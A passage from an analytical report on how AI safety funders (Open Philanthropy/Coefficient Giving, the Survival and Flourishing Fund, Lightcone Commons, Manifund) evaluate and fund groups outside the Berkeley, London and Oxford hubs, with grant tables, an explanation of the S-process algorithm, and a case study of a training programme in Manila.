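This could help a group that only one officer at Open Philanthropy had heard of. An officer who had visited a promising organisation in Warsaw, for example, would not have to persuade colleagues who had never been there. But the officer would first have to know about the organisation, and Toner wrote that many opportunities came from other people working in the same field. The officer's contacts therefore mattered, as a manager's did at the LTFF.

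Investigators have to put their reasoning in writing. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) contains some of the internal guidance for programme officers. Officers consider how the grant fits with other work in the field, how good the grantee's leadership is, whether the grantee is well placed to do the work, and the grant's size, length and cost-effectiveness. They also note their reservations and predict how the grant will turn out. According to Davis, investigators score those predictions when a renewal comes up. Open Philanthropy therefore probably holds written forecasts about many of its European grantees, which would be far more useful for judging its decisions than anything on its public pages.

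### What the open calls asked for

An open call gives people a way to apply without already knowing an investigator. Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals covered six areas, including law, international agreements and technical ways to check what AI developers are doing. Applicants began with a short form that was meant to take no more than an hour. If staff liked it, the applicant spent another two to six hours on a full proposal, and an investigation could follow. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives six main criteria:

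- Theory of change: the project has a plausible way to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and the planned activities fit it.
- Track record: the applicant has managed similar projects well or shows other signs of promise.
- Strategic judgement: the applicant makes careful decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, explains their reasoning openly, and pays attention to how large an effect would be.
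- Project risks: the applicant knows the most important ways the project could fail or do harm.
- Cost-effectiveness: the budget is reasonable, counting the time the project takes from evaluators and collaborators.
- Scale: a first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

Staff looked mainly at the first three criteria when they read the short form. They judged applications "holistically" and published no weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell how strong a theory of change had to be to make up for a limited track record.

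People in any country could apply, but some of Open Philanthropy's preferences favoured applicants in places that already had an AI governance community. It generally preferred researchers who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or academic lab. It discouraged new organisations with broad aims, and it set a higher standard for general support than for a specific project. Researchers without a track record could strengthen an application by naming experienced advisers, who are easier to find in a place with many of them, such as Oxford. The test for training programmes was simpler, since either a solid track record or a compelling case could be enough.

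The usual minimum of $200,000 a year was a bigger obstacle for small groups. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of the same call, suggested that smaller projects try other funders first and come back if those said no. Its examples were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF (which is no longer an option), Founders Pledge, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Longview. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked Open Philanthropy for recommendations, and applicants who agreed to share their proposals with them had a much better chance of getting money. Together, however, these donors did not act on most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

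Local groups and courses fitted the other call better. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from projects that bring people into the field, support those already there, or inform public discussion. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The call covers part-time projects and small grants to individuals as well as funding for large organisations, and gives AI Safety Tokyo as an example of a group that brings people together in one place.

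This call describes the kinds of project the funder wants in much more detail than how staff compare them. For events, the funder is particularly interested in those that reach a new audience or create a meeting point where none existed. If staff apply this preference consistently, it should favour events in a city without an AI safety community over events in Berkeley.

Staff can also decide on these applications with little contact. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* says the capacity-building team usually takes at least one of three steps: sending written questions, arranging a call, or asking outside advisers with relevant expertise. An applicant in Seoul might get a grant after answering a few emails. But none of these steps requires the team to consult someone who knows the applicant's country, and its advisers are unlikely to know every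 applicant's local community.

### After the governance call closed

The governance call attracted more applications than staff had time to handle. On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy therefore announced that it would keep the call open but raise its standards, and would reject some proposals that it would previously have pursued.

Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year, but it wanted staff to spend more time identifying important gaps and ways to fill them. It said it would probably open more governance calls but didn't say when. The capacity-building call stayed open.

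The change could help or hurt applicants outside the hubs. Staff who search for gaps may notice that few people work on AI policy in Japan or Poland, and could encourage someone to start an organisation there. They could also reach capable people who would never have found an English-language application form. But a small think tank that no investigator has heard of can no longer introduce itself through this call with an hour's work.

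Which effect is larger depends on where staff look and whom they ask. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, describes temporary positions for junior grantmakers on another of the funder's AI teams. The junior grantmakers interview outside experts about possible projects, pitch neglected work to people who might take it on, and help new organisations get started. They work from the San Francisco Bay Area, for a team that made over $150 million in grants in 2025. Grantmakers there can interview an expert in Singapore remotely, but they are more likely to think of experts they have already met.

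Coefficient Giving could measure the effect by counting how many governance grants went to organisations outside the hubs before and after January 2026, and how many of those organisations its staff had already known. It has not published such a count.

### The page for AI Safety Hungary

Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Hungary $22,450 in November 2024 through the capacity-building call. The public grant page has three sentences. In one, Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would support educational seminars, personal career guidance "for talented individuals", and fellowship programmes that local groups run. The other two identify the call and the programme area, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

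None of this is evidence of quality. The page leaves out how many people had attended earlier seminars, what they did afterwards, and who ran the organisation. It contains no references, predictions or doubts, and no explanation of why $22,450 was the right amount. The word "talented" describes the people the group hoped to advise, not the group itself.

Toner wrote only two sentences about the Zürich workshop, but they included an opinion of the plan. The Hungarian page states no opinion, though a reader can infer one from the payment. An application form and a few written answers could easily have covered attendance, staff and earlier results, but the public can't check whether they did.

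Older pages for European grantees gave slightly more information about who made the decision. Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over three years for Matthias Hein's research at the University of Tübingen in Germany on making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them. The page lists Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey as the investigators and notes that they reviewed the text but did not write it. University staff also reviewed it. The page for a $590,000 grant for Wieland Brendel's early-career research at Tübingen uses the same format and lists Olsson and Nick Beckstead as the investigators.

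Those names told readers whom to ask about the grants, but neither page explains why Open Philanthropy chose Hein or Brendel over other researchers. A newer Tübingen page, for $575,000 towards research led by Matthias Bethge, doesn't explain the choice either, and it also omits the names of the people responsible. Open Philanthropy described his subject and the programme area in two sentences.

Open Philanthropy reduced the detail it published about its grants in two steps. In her original post, Toner promised fairly detailed explanations of why Open Philanthropy made each grant and what risks it saw, but an addition to the post in March 2017 ended that practice for most grants. Open Philanthropy was still adding notes about the investigators in 2020, as on its page for the Effective Altruism Foundation, but its page for AI Safety Hungary's November 2024 grant has no such note.

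### Grants outside the hubs

The grants below come from Open Philanthropy's pages and from two lists published by its main funding partner, Good Ventures: *Grants Database* and *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. An empty date cell means the month of the award is unconfirmed.

| Type | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Tübingen, Germany (Hein) | Research on robustness | $300,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
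| University | Tübingen, Germany (Brendel) | Research on robustness | $590,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| University | Tübingen, Germany (Bethge) | Research on robustness | $575,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| University | ETH Zürich, Switzerland | Research on prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI system reads | $20,000 | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
| University | IIIT Hyderabad, India | Course on responsible and safe AI | $7,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
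| Local organisation | AI Safety Hungary | Seminars, career advice and fellowships | $22,450 | November 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Local organisation | EA Netherlands | AI safety retreat | $25,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Local organisation | Effective Altruism Germany | Ten-day ML4Good bootcamp | €53,000 (about $57,000) | | Open Philanthropy |
| Local organisation | Epistea, Czechia | AI safety conference | $200,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
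| Local organisation | Simon Institute, Switzerland | General support for two years | $1,461,194 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Wider programme | Training for Good | Operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship | $461,069 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Wider programme | ML4Good | AI safety bootcamps | $140,382 | | Open Philanthropy |
| Wider programme | ML4Good | AI safety bootcamps | $954,911 | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
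| Wider programme | Talos Network | General support | $662,378 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |

The wider programmes are harder to assign to a region. ML4Good runs bootcamps around the world, so some of its money may have paid for events outside Europe and Asia. Training for Good is included because of its fellowship on EU policy. The Talos Network is included tentatively, because Good Ventures' list does not give its location.

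Universities received about $1.49 million of the money in the table, nearly all of it for three researchers in Tübingen. The local organisations received about $1.77 million, but 83% of that went to the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, and the other four shared about $304,000. A group that wants to run seminars or a retreat in its own country seems to be asking for a very different sort of grant than an established think tank would, and can expect much less.

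The amounts in the table total about $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy recommended nearly as much, $5.42 million, in a single grant for the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative. That grant was unusually large and the table is incomplete, so the comparison can't show what share of the funder's money goes outside the hubs. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million in its main AI programme alone, and Good Ventures' database lists 2,289 grants across all causes.

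The only Asian recipient in the table is the institute in Hyderabad, with $7,000. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for money to develop courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking, and it gave the course's title and said who taught it. Searches for recipients in Japan and Singapore found no AI safety grants. The table also has no row for France, South Korea or China, or for AI Safety Asia, Concordia AI or Tokyo's AI Alignment Network. It covers only part of the database, so Open Philanthropy may have supported recipients that are missing from the table.

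Separate evidence about Japan comes from Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, who spent about 120 hours examining the finances and grant applications of Japanese AI safety groups. Koskinen estimated that AI Safety Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network had budgets close to zero. In 2026 people Koskinen knew submitted 20 to 25 applications to various funders, and only tiny requests for event venues succeeded. Koskinen was trying to raise $2.1 million for these groups and so had an interest in making the shortage look serious, but a director is well placed to know whether their own organisation has money. The reported shortage is striking because Coefficient Giving used AI Safety Tokyo as an example of the kind of group it would like to fund.

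Funders may have rejected some Japanese groups because their plans were weak. Koskinen listed unclear research plans among the common reasons for failure, along with visa, tax and banking problems that stop some people from accepting foreign money. Others never applied because they thought their chances were too low or did not know that foreign funding existed. Many had heard only of Coefficient Giving and the LTFF.

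Time was the most common complaint. Koskinen estimated that a successful search for a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours, whereas Coefficient Giving expects an investigation to take about 20 hours of a potential grantee's time. The figures are compatible because Koskinen's includes the unsuccessful applications that come first. If an applicant needs ten attempts to find an interested funder, one funder's short form saves them little time. Koskinen proposed a Japanese organisation that would apply to foreign funders on applicants' behalf and then distribute the money. It would already know the applicants and the local language.

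### The argument over short pages

Open Philanthropy once regarded explaining its grants publicly as part of its job. Toner wrote that most funders ask grantees for long proposals, which grantees must tailor to each funder. Open Philanthropy would instead rely on conversations and short documents, and write its own public account of each grant. This saved grantees time and still let outsiders see the reasoning.

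In 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant, which it described as part of a continuing change in its thinking about openness. It would put basic information about nearly all grants in its database and save longer explanations for those that were larger, more controversial or more interesting to readers. Under that policy, one would expect a short page for a $22,450 grant in Hungary.

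A year later, Davis argued more fully for dropping another plan, which was to review each grant's results in depth and publish the reviews. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. If a grant had a 50% chance of working and failed, the failure alone is weak evidence that the grant was a bad decision. Groups that build a field or try to influence policy also rarely have clear results within the period of one grant. Davis concluded that tracking individual grants closely was not very informative, and that Open Philanthropy should publish results mainly when they were unusually clear or important.

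Critics have answered that this leaves the public with almost no information, even about very large grants. They point to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that received $10.7 million in 2022. The published explanation gave the amount, the purpose (general support over 18 months) and a one-sentence description of the organisation. The critics want to know how Open Philanthropy reaches such decisions, including how much influence Moskovitz and Tuna have over the biggest ones.

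The Redwood example is a good objection, because the 2017 policy promised more detail for larger grants in particular. It also shows that Open Philanthropy wrote some of its shortest pages about grantees in the hubs. But other funders in the Bay Area could easily ask about Redwood in person, whereas a funder evaluating AI Safety Hungary has fewer people to ask and would benefit more from a written opinion.

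Davis's argument is convincing about results but doesn't justify leaving out the original reasons. If the outcome of a risky grant is weak evidence of whether the decision was sensible, readers need to see what the investigator knew and expected at the time. The investigator has already written this down for the approvers.

If turning each internal write-up into a public page took five hours, publishing write-ups for all 2,289 grants in Good Ventures' database would take more than 11,000 hours, or about six years of one person's time. Publishing frank criticism could also hurt a small organisation with few other possible funders. And if grantees review the text first, as Tübingen's staff did, the published version may omit the reservations that made the original useful.

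Those drawbacks are a stronger reason to withhold the full write-up than to publish no evidence at all. A sentence on how many people had attended AI Safety Hungary's seminars would have taken minutes to write and probably wouldn't have embarrassed anyone.

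## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combined its evaluators' scores

Each evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls them recommenders, directs a share of the money. The S-process combines their choices and can give money to an organisation that only one of them supports. Recommenders therefore don't have to persuade each other, unlike an investigator at Open Philanthropy, who had to persuade senior colleagues before a grant could go ahead.

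AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Habryka is the LTFF manager who disliked adding up his colleagues' scores. The "S" stands for "simulation". Recommenders and funders use an app that simulates where the money would go if they changed their inputs.

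### From the application to the payout

An applicant fills in an online form about the project's team, budget and plan for impact. The form is also a request for a "speculation grant", a quick early payment from a "speculator" chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). An applicant needs this grant to be sure of a place in the main round. Recommenders can add an application without one, but SFF says this is rare, and over 95% of applications in past rounds had one.

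A group in Warsaw has to convince a speculator before any recommender has to look at it. Speculators get their money back, or more, if the recommenders later rate the grant highly. This rewards them for finding good projects early, but also gives them a reason to prefer applicants they expect the recommenders to like.

The main round has twelve recommenders. Six work on the main track, three on a Freedom track about avoiding concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness track about using AI to give more power to people who have little. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, is one of the fullest accounts of what they do. He wrote that recommenders in 2024 had three or four three-hour meetings with the others on their track. Between meetings they read applications, interviewed some applicants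 and estimated how much good each further dollar would do.

These estimates form a marginal value function, a curve that starts at the value of an applicant's first dollar and usually falls as the applicant receives more. In 2021 recommenders set only three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. By 2024 they could build the curve from straight segments, which made it easy to give an applicant's first $100,000 a very high priority and anything more almost none. Under the old system, asking for $500,000 almost automatically made it easier to get the first $100,000, which was bad for small groups that asked only for what they needed.

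Recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applications. The funder then draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar. The pseudocode below is based on SFF's and Zvi's descriptions. V(r, a, x) is the value that recommender r assigns to the next dollar for applicant a, who has already received x dollars. F(r, b) is the value that the funder assigns to letting recommender r direct another dollar after the first b.

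1. Set x to zero for every applicant and b to zero for every recommender.
2. Choose the recommender with the highest F(r, b).
3. Give $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender has the highest V(r, a, x).
4. Add $1,000 to that applicant's x and that recommender's b.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In Zvi's slightly different account of step 2, the funders decide how much each recommender can give away, and the recommenders take turns giving until their money is gone. In both versions, x includes money from every recommender, so if a colleague has already funded your favourite applicant, your next $1,000 is more likely to go to your second choice.

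The software also adds a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocates money according to the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. At the end, the funder can adjust the amounts, and SFF deducts any speculation grant the applicant has already received.

### An invented example

Suppose a funder has $80,000 to distribute in steps of $20,000, and its recommenders are Alice and Ben. Both know an institute in Berkeley, but only Alice knows a group in Warsaw, and Ben gives the group no value because he has no evidence about it. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar to each organization in successive steps.

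| Recommender and applicant | First $20,000 | Second $20,000 | Third $20,000 | Fourth $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Berkeley institute | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Alice, Warsaw group | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, Berkeley institute | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben, Warsaw group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the funder trusts them equally, each directs $40,000. Alice gives her first $20,000 to the Warsaw group, because 8 is more than 6, and Ben gives his to the institute. Alice then gives her second $20,000 to the Warsaw group, because 7 is more than 5, and Ben gives his to the institute again.

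If the funder instead lets Ben direct three steps and Alice one, the Warsaw group still gets $20,000. But if the funder averages the two curves, the first step for Warsaw has a value of only 4, the average of 8 and 0. The four steps for the institute have values of 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, so the institute gets all the money.

| How the funder divides the money | Berkeley institute | Warsaw group |
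|---|---|---|
| Equally between Alice and Ben | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| One quarter to Alice, three quarters to Ben | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| All to Ben | $80,000 | $0 |
| All by the average of their curves | $80,000 | $0 |

Ben's money can help the Warsaw group even if Alice prefers the institute. Suppose she values the institute's four steps at 9, 7, 5 and 3, and Warsaw's first step at 6. With equal shares, her first $20,000 goes to the institute, and Ben adds another $20,000. The institute's next step is now worth only 5 to her, so her remaining $20,000 goes to Warsaw. Ben has helped a group he knows nothing about by paying for something Alice would otherwise have funded.

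### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published two totals for 2025: $34.33 million, which it recommended, and $34.92 million, which includes another $0.59 million that some applicants had already received. These applicants' speculation grants were larger than the amounts the recommenders later recommended. For example, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco had a speculation grant of $433,911 but a recommendation of $289,000, and it kept the difference.

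Both totals also include $9.71 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. If no recipient had raised outside money, the round would have distributed about $25.2 million. Applicants could choose to receive some or all of their money this way, at a rate they set between $0.25 and $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. The algorithm raised the ratings of applicants who accepted a pledge because it counted the outside donations as part of the benefit.

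SFF's table has 88 rows, which add up to the $34.33 million, though an outside tally counted 89 recipients. Two organisations appear twice in the table with different projects. The recommendations came from only about 120 proposals. Ethan, who runs the company behind SFF, gave that number in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by a recommender named Zach. A proposal in the round therefore had roughly a three in four chance of getting something. For a group that needed any grant at all, getting past the speculators was probably harder, and SFF doesn't publish how many applicants they turned down or where those applicants lived.

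### Recipients outside the hubs

The count below locates each recipient in SFF's table by its known base or, if that is unclear, by the legal form of the charity that receives its money. "z.s." marks a Czech association, "e.V." a German association, and "Stichting" a Dutch foundation. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and some rows differ slightly from their totals because of rounding.

| Recipient | Location | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
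|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Research | Prague | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 706 |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | 192 | 0 | 29 | 116 | 336 |
| SaferAI | France | 0 | 307 | 4 | 0 | 311 |
| OAISIS | Germany (by sponsor) | 197 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 251 |
| Live Theory | Czechia (by sponsor) | 69 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Legal Safety Lab | Netherlands (by legal form) | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
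| FABRIC | Czechia (by legal form) | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| ALTER | Israel | 0 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | Czechia (by sponsor) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

These ten recipients make up 11% of the rows and received about $2.43 million, or 7% of the money. Only two of them are in Asia, and they received 1.2%. The ten received an average of about $243,000, compared with $409,000 for everyone else. Four organisations in London and Oxford received almost as much as all ten together.

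Three of the ten are in the table only because a Czech or German charity receives their money, and the people involved may live elsewhere. Without those three, the share falls to about 6%. The count may also miss projects that use American sponsors. Two of these sponsors, Ashgro and the Players Philanthropy Fund, appear in eleven rows, including the one for AI Safety Camp. If all eleven projects were in Europe or Asia outside the hubs, the share would rise to 14%. That is unlikely, but other American charities may also host projects outside the hubs.

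Nobody has published how many of the 120 or so proposals came from non-hub applicants, so their 7% share isn't evidence that recommenders disliked them. Later simulations suggest that the recommenders wanted to give several of them more. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff reran the algorithm with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. With the larger sum, ALTER would have received another $260,000 on top of its $82,000, OAISIS's German sponsor another $300,000, and SaferAI another $240,000. Together with additions for the Singapore hub and for Epistea, the Czech sponsor, these increases come to about $1.16 million, or nearly 8% of the extra money, so the non-hub share would have stayed about the same.

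Matching pledges made some of the original amounts less certain. Six of the ten recipients had pledges, worth $620,000 in total, and needed to raise $518,000 from other donors to claim them in full. FABRIC's pledge covered $75,000 of its $85,000, so only $10,000 was guaranteed, though the extra weight the algorithm gave to matching may have helped it get its recommendation. Raising matching donations is surely easier in Berkeley, where many AI safety donors live, than in Prague.

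### What recommenders read

In 2024 Zvi had well over 100 applications to assess and directed roughly $1 million. For most of them, he read the application once, looked at some of the links and documents, and decided the applicant was very unlikely to reach his bar. He investigated the others by emailing people who might know about them and sometimes calling the applicant. Apart from the group discussions, even the most promising applicants rarely got more than 30 to 60 minutes of his time on the phone and a similar amount off it.

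He was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as impressive work he could check, or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He asked himself whether this favoured insiders over outsiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for it but expected that he had not done enough, and he apologised to applicants whose projects might have convinced him given more time.

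Some of his other choices hurt non-hub groups, while others helped them. He sharply lowered his ratings of projects that recruit or train people for the field, partly because he expected other recommenders to rate them highly. Many of the smaller European grantees of the LTFF and Open Philanthropy ran such projects. But he raised his ratings of organisations that other funders would find hard to assess, and he tried to reward modest requests. Both should have helped small groups with unusual plans.

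The next year, Zvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had again spent far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every potentially exciting application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

In 2026 the main round grew to about 200 proposals. Recommenders had to skim every proposal and form an opinion on at least 50. According to Zach, SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work and asked them to spend one of those hours glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zach didn't think this pace was feasible. He believed he had not read any application in full, and said that recommenders often used AI summaries instead.

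If the 30 hours included three or four meetings like those in 2024, recommenders had 18 to 21 hours left for everything else, or about 22 to 25 minutes for each of 50 proposals. A recommender who gave one unfamiliar group the 5 extra hours that Habryka thought such applicants needed would use about a quarter of that time. Zvi and Zach both worked longer than SFF asked, but each recommender chose whether to spend extra hours on unfamiliar applicants.

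Ethan disputed parts of Zach's account. He wrote that recommenders did divide up the proposals, by marking in the app which ones they would investigate more deeply. This could help an unfamiliar applicant, because one person can do the research and share notes with the rest. Zach had acknowledged that recommenders could read each other's notes but thought the division of labour worked badly. Zach also pointed out that nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. SFF changes its recommenders every round, so a group in Singapore that spent hours explaining itself to one recommender may have to start again with someone new.

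Zach also worried that some recommenders' curves didn't match their beliefs. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after Zach objected. Another recommender, who thought this might refer to them, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the critique. Setting that limit too low affects only the largest organisations. For small groups, mistakes with matching pledges are a bigger risk, because Zach expected several recommenders to leave those settings at their defaults. He still judged SFF's grants moderately good, and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

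### Whether one enthusiast is enough

The algorithm gives money to every recommender's top priorities, so Zvi advises applicants to focus mainly on finding a recommender who will champion their project. SFF similarly says in its 2025 announcement that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

The 2025 table supports this, although it gives amounts by track, not by person. Thirty of the 88 recommendations came entirely from one track. So did five of the ten non-hub recommendations, including the $400,000 for the Simon Institute, which came from the main track. Each track had three or six members, so several people may have backed each of these groups.

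Opposition didn't prevent grants either. At least two recommenders wanted to publicly disown the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000. If a recommender can fund an organisation that colleagues oppose, it should not be an obstacle that colleagues are unfamiliar with an organisation.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender gives some idea of what would happen without champions. It contributed to 31 of the 88 recommendations but to only one of the ten outside the hubs, which was for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. That fits the invented example, in which averaging eliminated the less familiar group, but with only ten cases it could easily be chance. The Simon Institute, for one, may have received nothing from the average because the main track had already given it as much as most recommenders thought it could use.

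A recommender's support also helped an applicant more when the recommender had more money to direct. In 2025 Tallinn's weighting gave the three Freedom recommenders $13.99 million, though SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for their track. The three Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, so on average each Freedom recommender controlled almost eight times as much. This made a large difference to ACS Research, which received $689,000 of its $706,000 from the Freedom track.

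In 2025, the Fairness track's recommenders directed only about $33,000 to the ten non-hub recipients, although the track might seem better suited to applicants far from the hubs. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) described the track's aims as including more inclusive AI governance and empowering the "global majority", a term for people outside the wealthy West. Liron Shapira, a main-track recommender in 2026, used his newsletter to urge people to apply. SFF allows recommenders to solicit applications, so an organisation that has not heard of the fund may still be invited to apply, but only if a recommender knows it exists.

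One enthusiastic recommender can therefore secure a grant for a group the others don't know, as long as that recommender ranks it near the top of their list and Tallinn gives them enough to spend. Mild approval helps much less. Zvi, for example, expected to run out of money before funding every applicant in his highest category. An organisation in Tokyo that six recommenders consider "probably good" could get nothing, even though a single recommender who had visited and loved it could have secured it several hundred thousand dollars.

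### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open a version of the S-process to many more funders. He expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the LTFF (which is closing) and others. Applications closed on 22 August, and recommendations are due around 22 October. After that, he plans a new round every three months.

The central idea is the same. Evaluators, the platform's term for recommenders, rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders say how much they trust each evaluator. Funders can also choose projects directly. No evaluator or funder can block someone else's grant, so one supporter with money is still enough to get a project funded.

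The main mathematical change is that supporters of the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets instead of taking turns. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. Each pays half of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Sharing the cost of popular projects leaves each evaluator with more money for projects that nobody else has noticed.

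Habryka also removed several of SFF's requirements. An applicant no longer needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and the application has only four required sections. Individuals can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor, which helps applicants in countries where no local charity will sponsor them. Habryka warned that applicants in Russia and India would probably not receive money even if evaluators liked their projects, because he had found it almost impossible to send funds there.

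The platform has no special tracks, and evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings, so they can concentrate on subjects they know well. Zvi, an evaluator in the first round, plans to skip most applications outside his main interests. This gives evaluators more time for each project they choose, and someone who knows AI policy in Japan could specialise in it. But if no evaluator has that knowledge, a Japanese application may get less attention than it would at SFF, where every recommender must at least skim it. A screening team reads and tags all the applications, which reduces the risk that everyone overlooks one.

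In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to see comments from earlier rounds that the commenters have shared widely. A non-hub group might then have to explain itself only once to evaluators who don't know it, but an early mistake about the group could also last longer.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which gives them little financial reason to spend a day learning about a small group in Warsaw. An evaluator who is the sole supporter of a $30,000 grant earns $600 from it, or $60 to $120 an hour if the work takes five to ten hours of interviews and reference calls. A $500,000 grant to a famous organisation in Berkeley would pay $10,000 and might need no calls. Evaluators who care about the results may do the extra work anyway, and good research on obscure projects could persuade funders to trust them with more money.

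## How regrantors, donor funds and a European pooled fund explain their grants

A regrantor on Manifund can fund a group that nobody else there knows. Each regrantor has a budget of $50,000 to $400,000, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, in which Richardson, a Manifund employee, looks back at some of its grants. No committee votes on how to spend the money. Manifund can veto a grant but strongly defers to the regrantor's judgement. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund examines those more closely.

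Manifund's regrantors work in public, unlike the evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Applicants post their plans on a web page where anyone can comment or donate, and Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and explanation there. When it launched the programme in 2023, Manifund argued that this would hold regrantors accountable and give each a track record.

Manifund advises regrantors to "Fund people, not projects" and would like them to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. Habryka thought an unfamiliar applicant needed five to ten extra hours, so one such applicant could take up a month or two of that minimum.

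### A training programme in Manila

In 2023 three people in Manila asked for $73,460 for their new organisation, WhiteBox Research, to train 10 to 15 others in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They could have run a shorter version for $34,700. Renan Araujo, a regrantor who had spent a year and a half searching for talented people in Brazil, gave $12,000 and explained why in a comment on the application, Manifund's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*.

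Araujo wanted more programmes outside the main hub, and was particularly interested in Southeast Asia because of its large population and geopolitical importance. As far as he could tell, nobody else was trying to fill the gap there. His evidence about the founders came mostly from talking to them. He had spoken to one, Brian Tan, months earlier, and to the whole team on the day he wrote. Tan had seemed organised and competent, and Araujo valued his earlier work for effective altruism groups. He knew less about the other two. Each founder had listed three references, but Araujo did not mention contacting any of the references.

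He also listed his doubts, which makes it possible to compare them with what the founders later reported.

| Araujo's doubt | Why he gave the money anyway | What the founders later reported |
|---|---|---|
| The founders were too junior to mentor participants well | The bet still looked good on average | Three outside researchers agreed to be mentors |
| Participants might end up making AI more powerful instead of safer | The founders knew about the risk, and AI was already popular | No result posted on Manifund |
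| Manila might not have enough talented people, and training near a hub might be better value | Trying it would teach the field something, and visas keep many people out of the hubs | 53 people applied and 13 joined |
| The founders might not be able to run an organisation | Their experience, especially Tan's | 10 of the 13 reached the research phase, though one founder left because of ill health |

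Gaurav Yadav, another community builder, had commented before Araujo decided. He had seen Tan's messages in online groups for over a year and expected him to carry out the plan. But he doubted that a team with one person experienced in this research could mentor 10 to 15 participants. He also thought there was a 60% chance that interpretability was already slightly crowded, whereas the founders had called their chosen problems highly neglected. The founders replied that they would find a research adviser, and Araujo said the exchange had been useful. Managers at the LTFF had similar discussions on private calls.

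The outcome is harder to judge than it appears in the table. The founders originally hoped that their participants would win at least third place in an interpretability hackathon or an equally credible competition. Four participants came third in a hackathon on testing AI systems, with advice from a WhiteBox staff member.

The main goal changed more. In 2023 the founders wanted to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research within nine months. By spring 2024 they aimed to get at least one participant into a full-time AI safety research fellowship by the end of the year. In their second Manifund application, that summer, they said a half-time fellowship, a job or a grant would also count. They raised their estimated chance of meeting this goal from 52% to 75% after another organisation invited five participants to its research programme.

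The new target may have been more realistic, since WhiteBox had chosen participants with an average age of 21 who needed more preparation than expected. A $61,460 grant from the LTFF had brought WhiteBox's funding to about what the founders originally wanted, so lack of money doesn't explain the change. The old and new goals are both still public, so anyone can compare them. AI Safety Hungary has no published goal to compare with its results.

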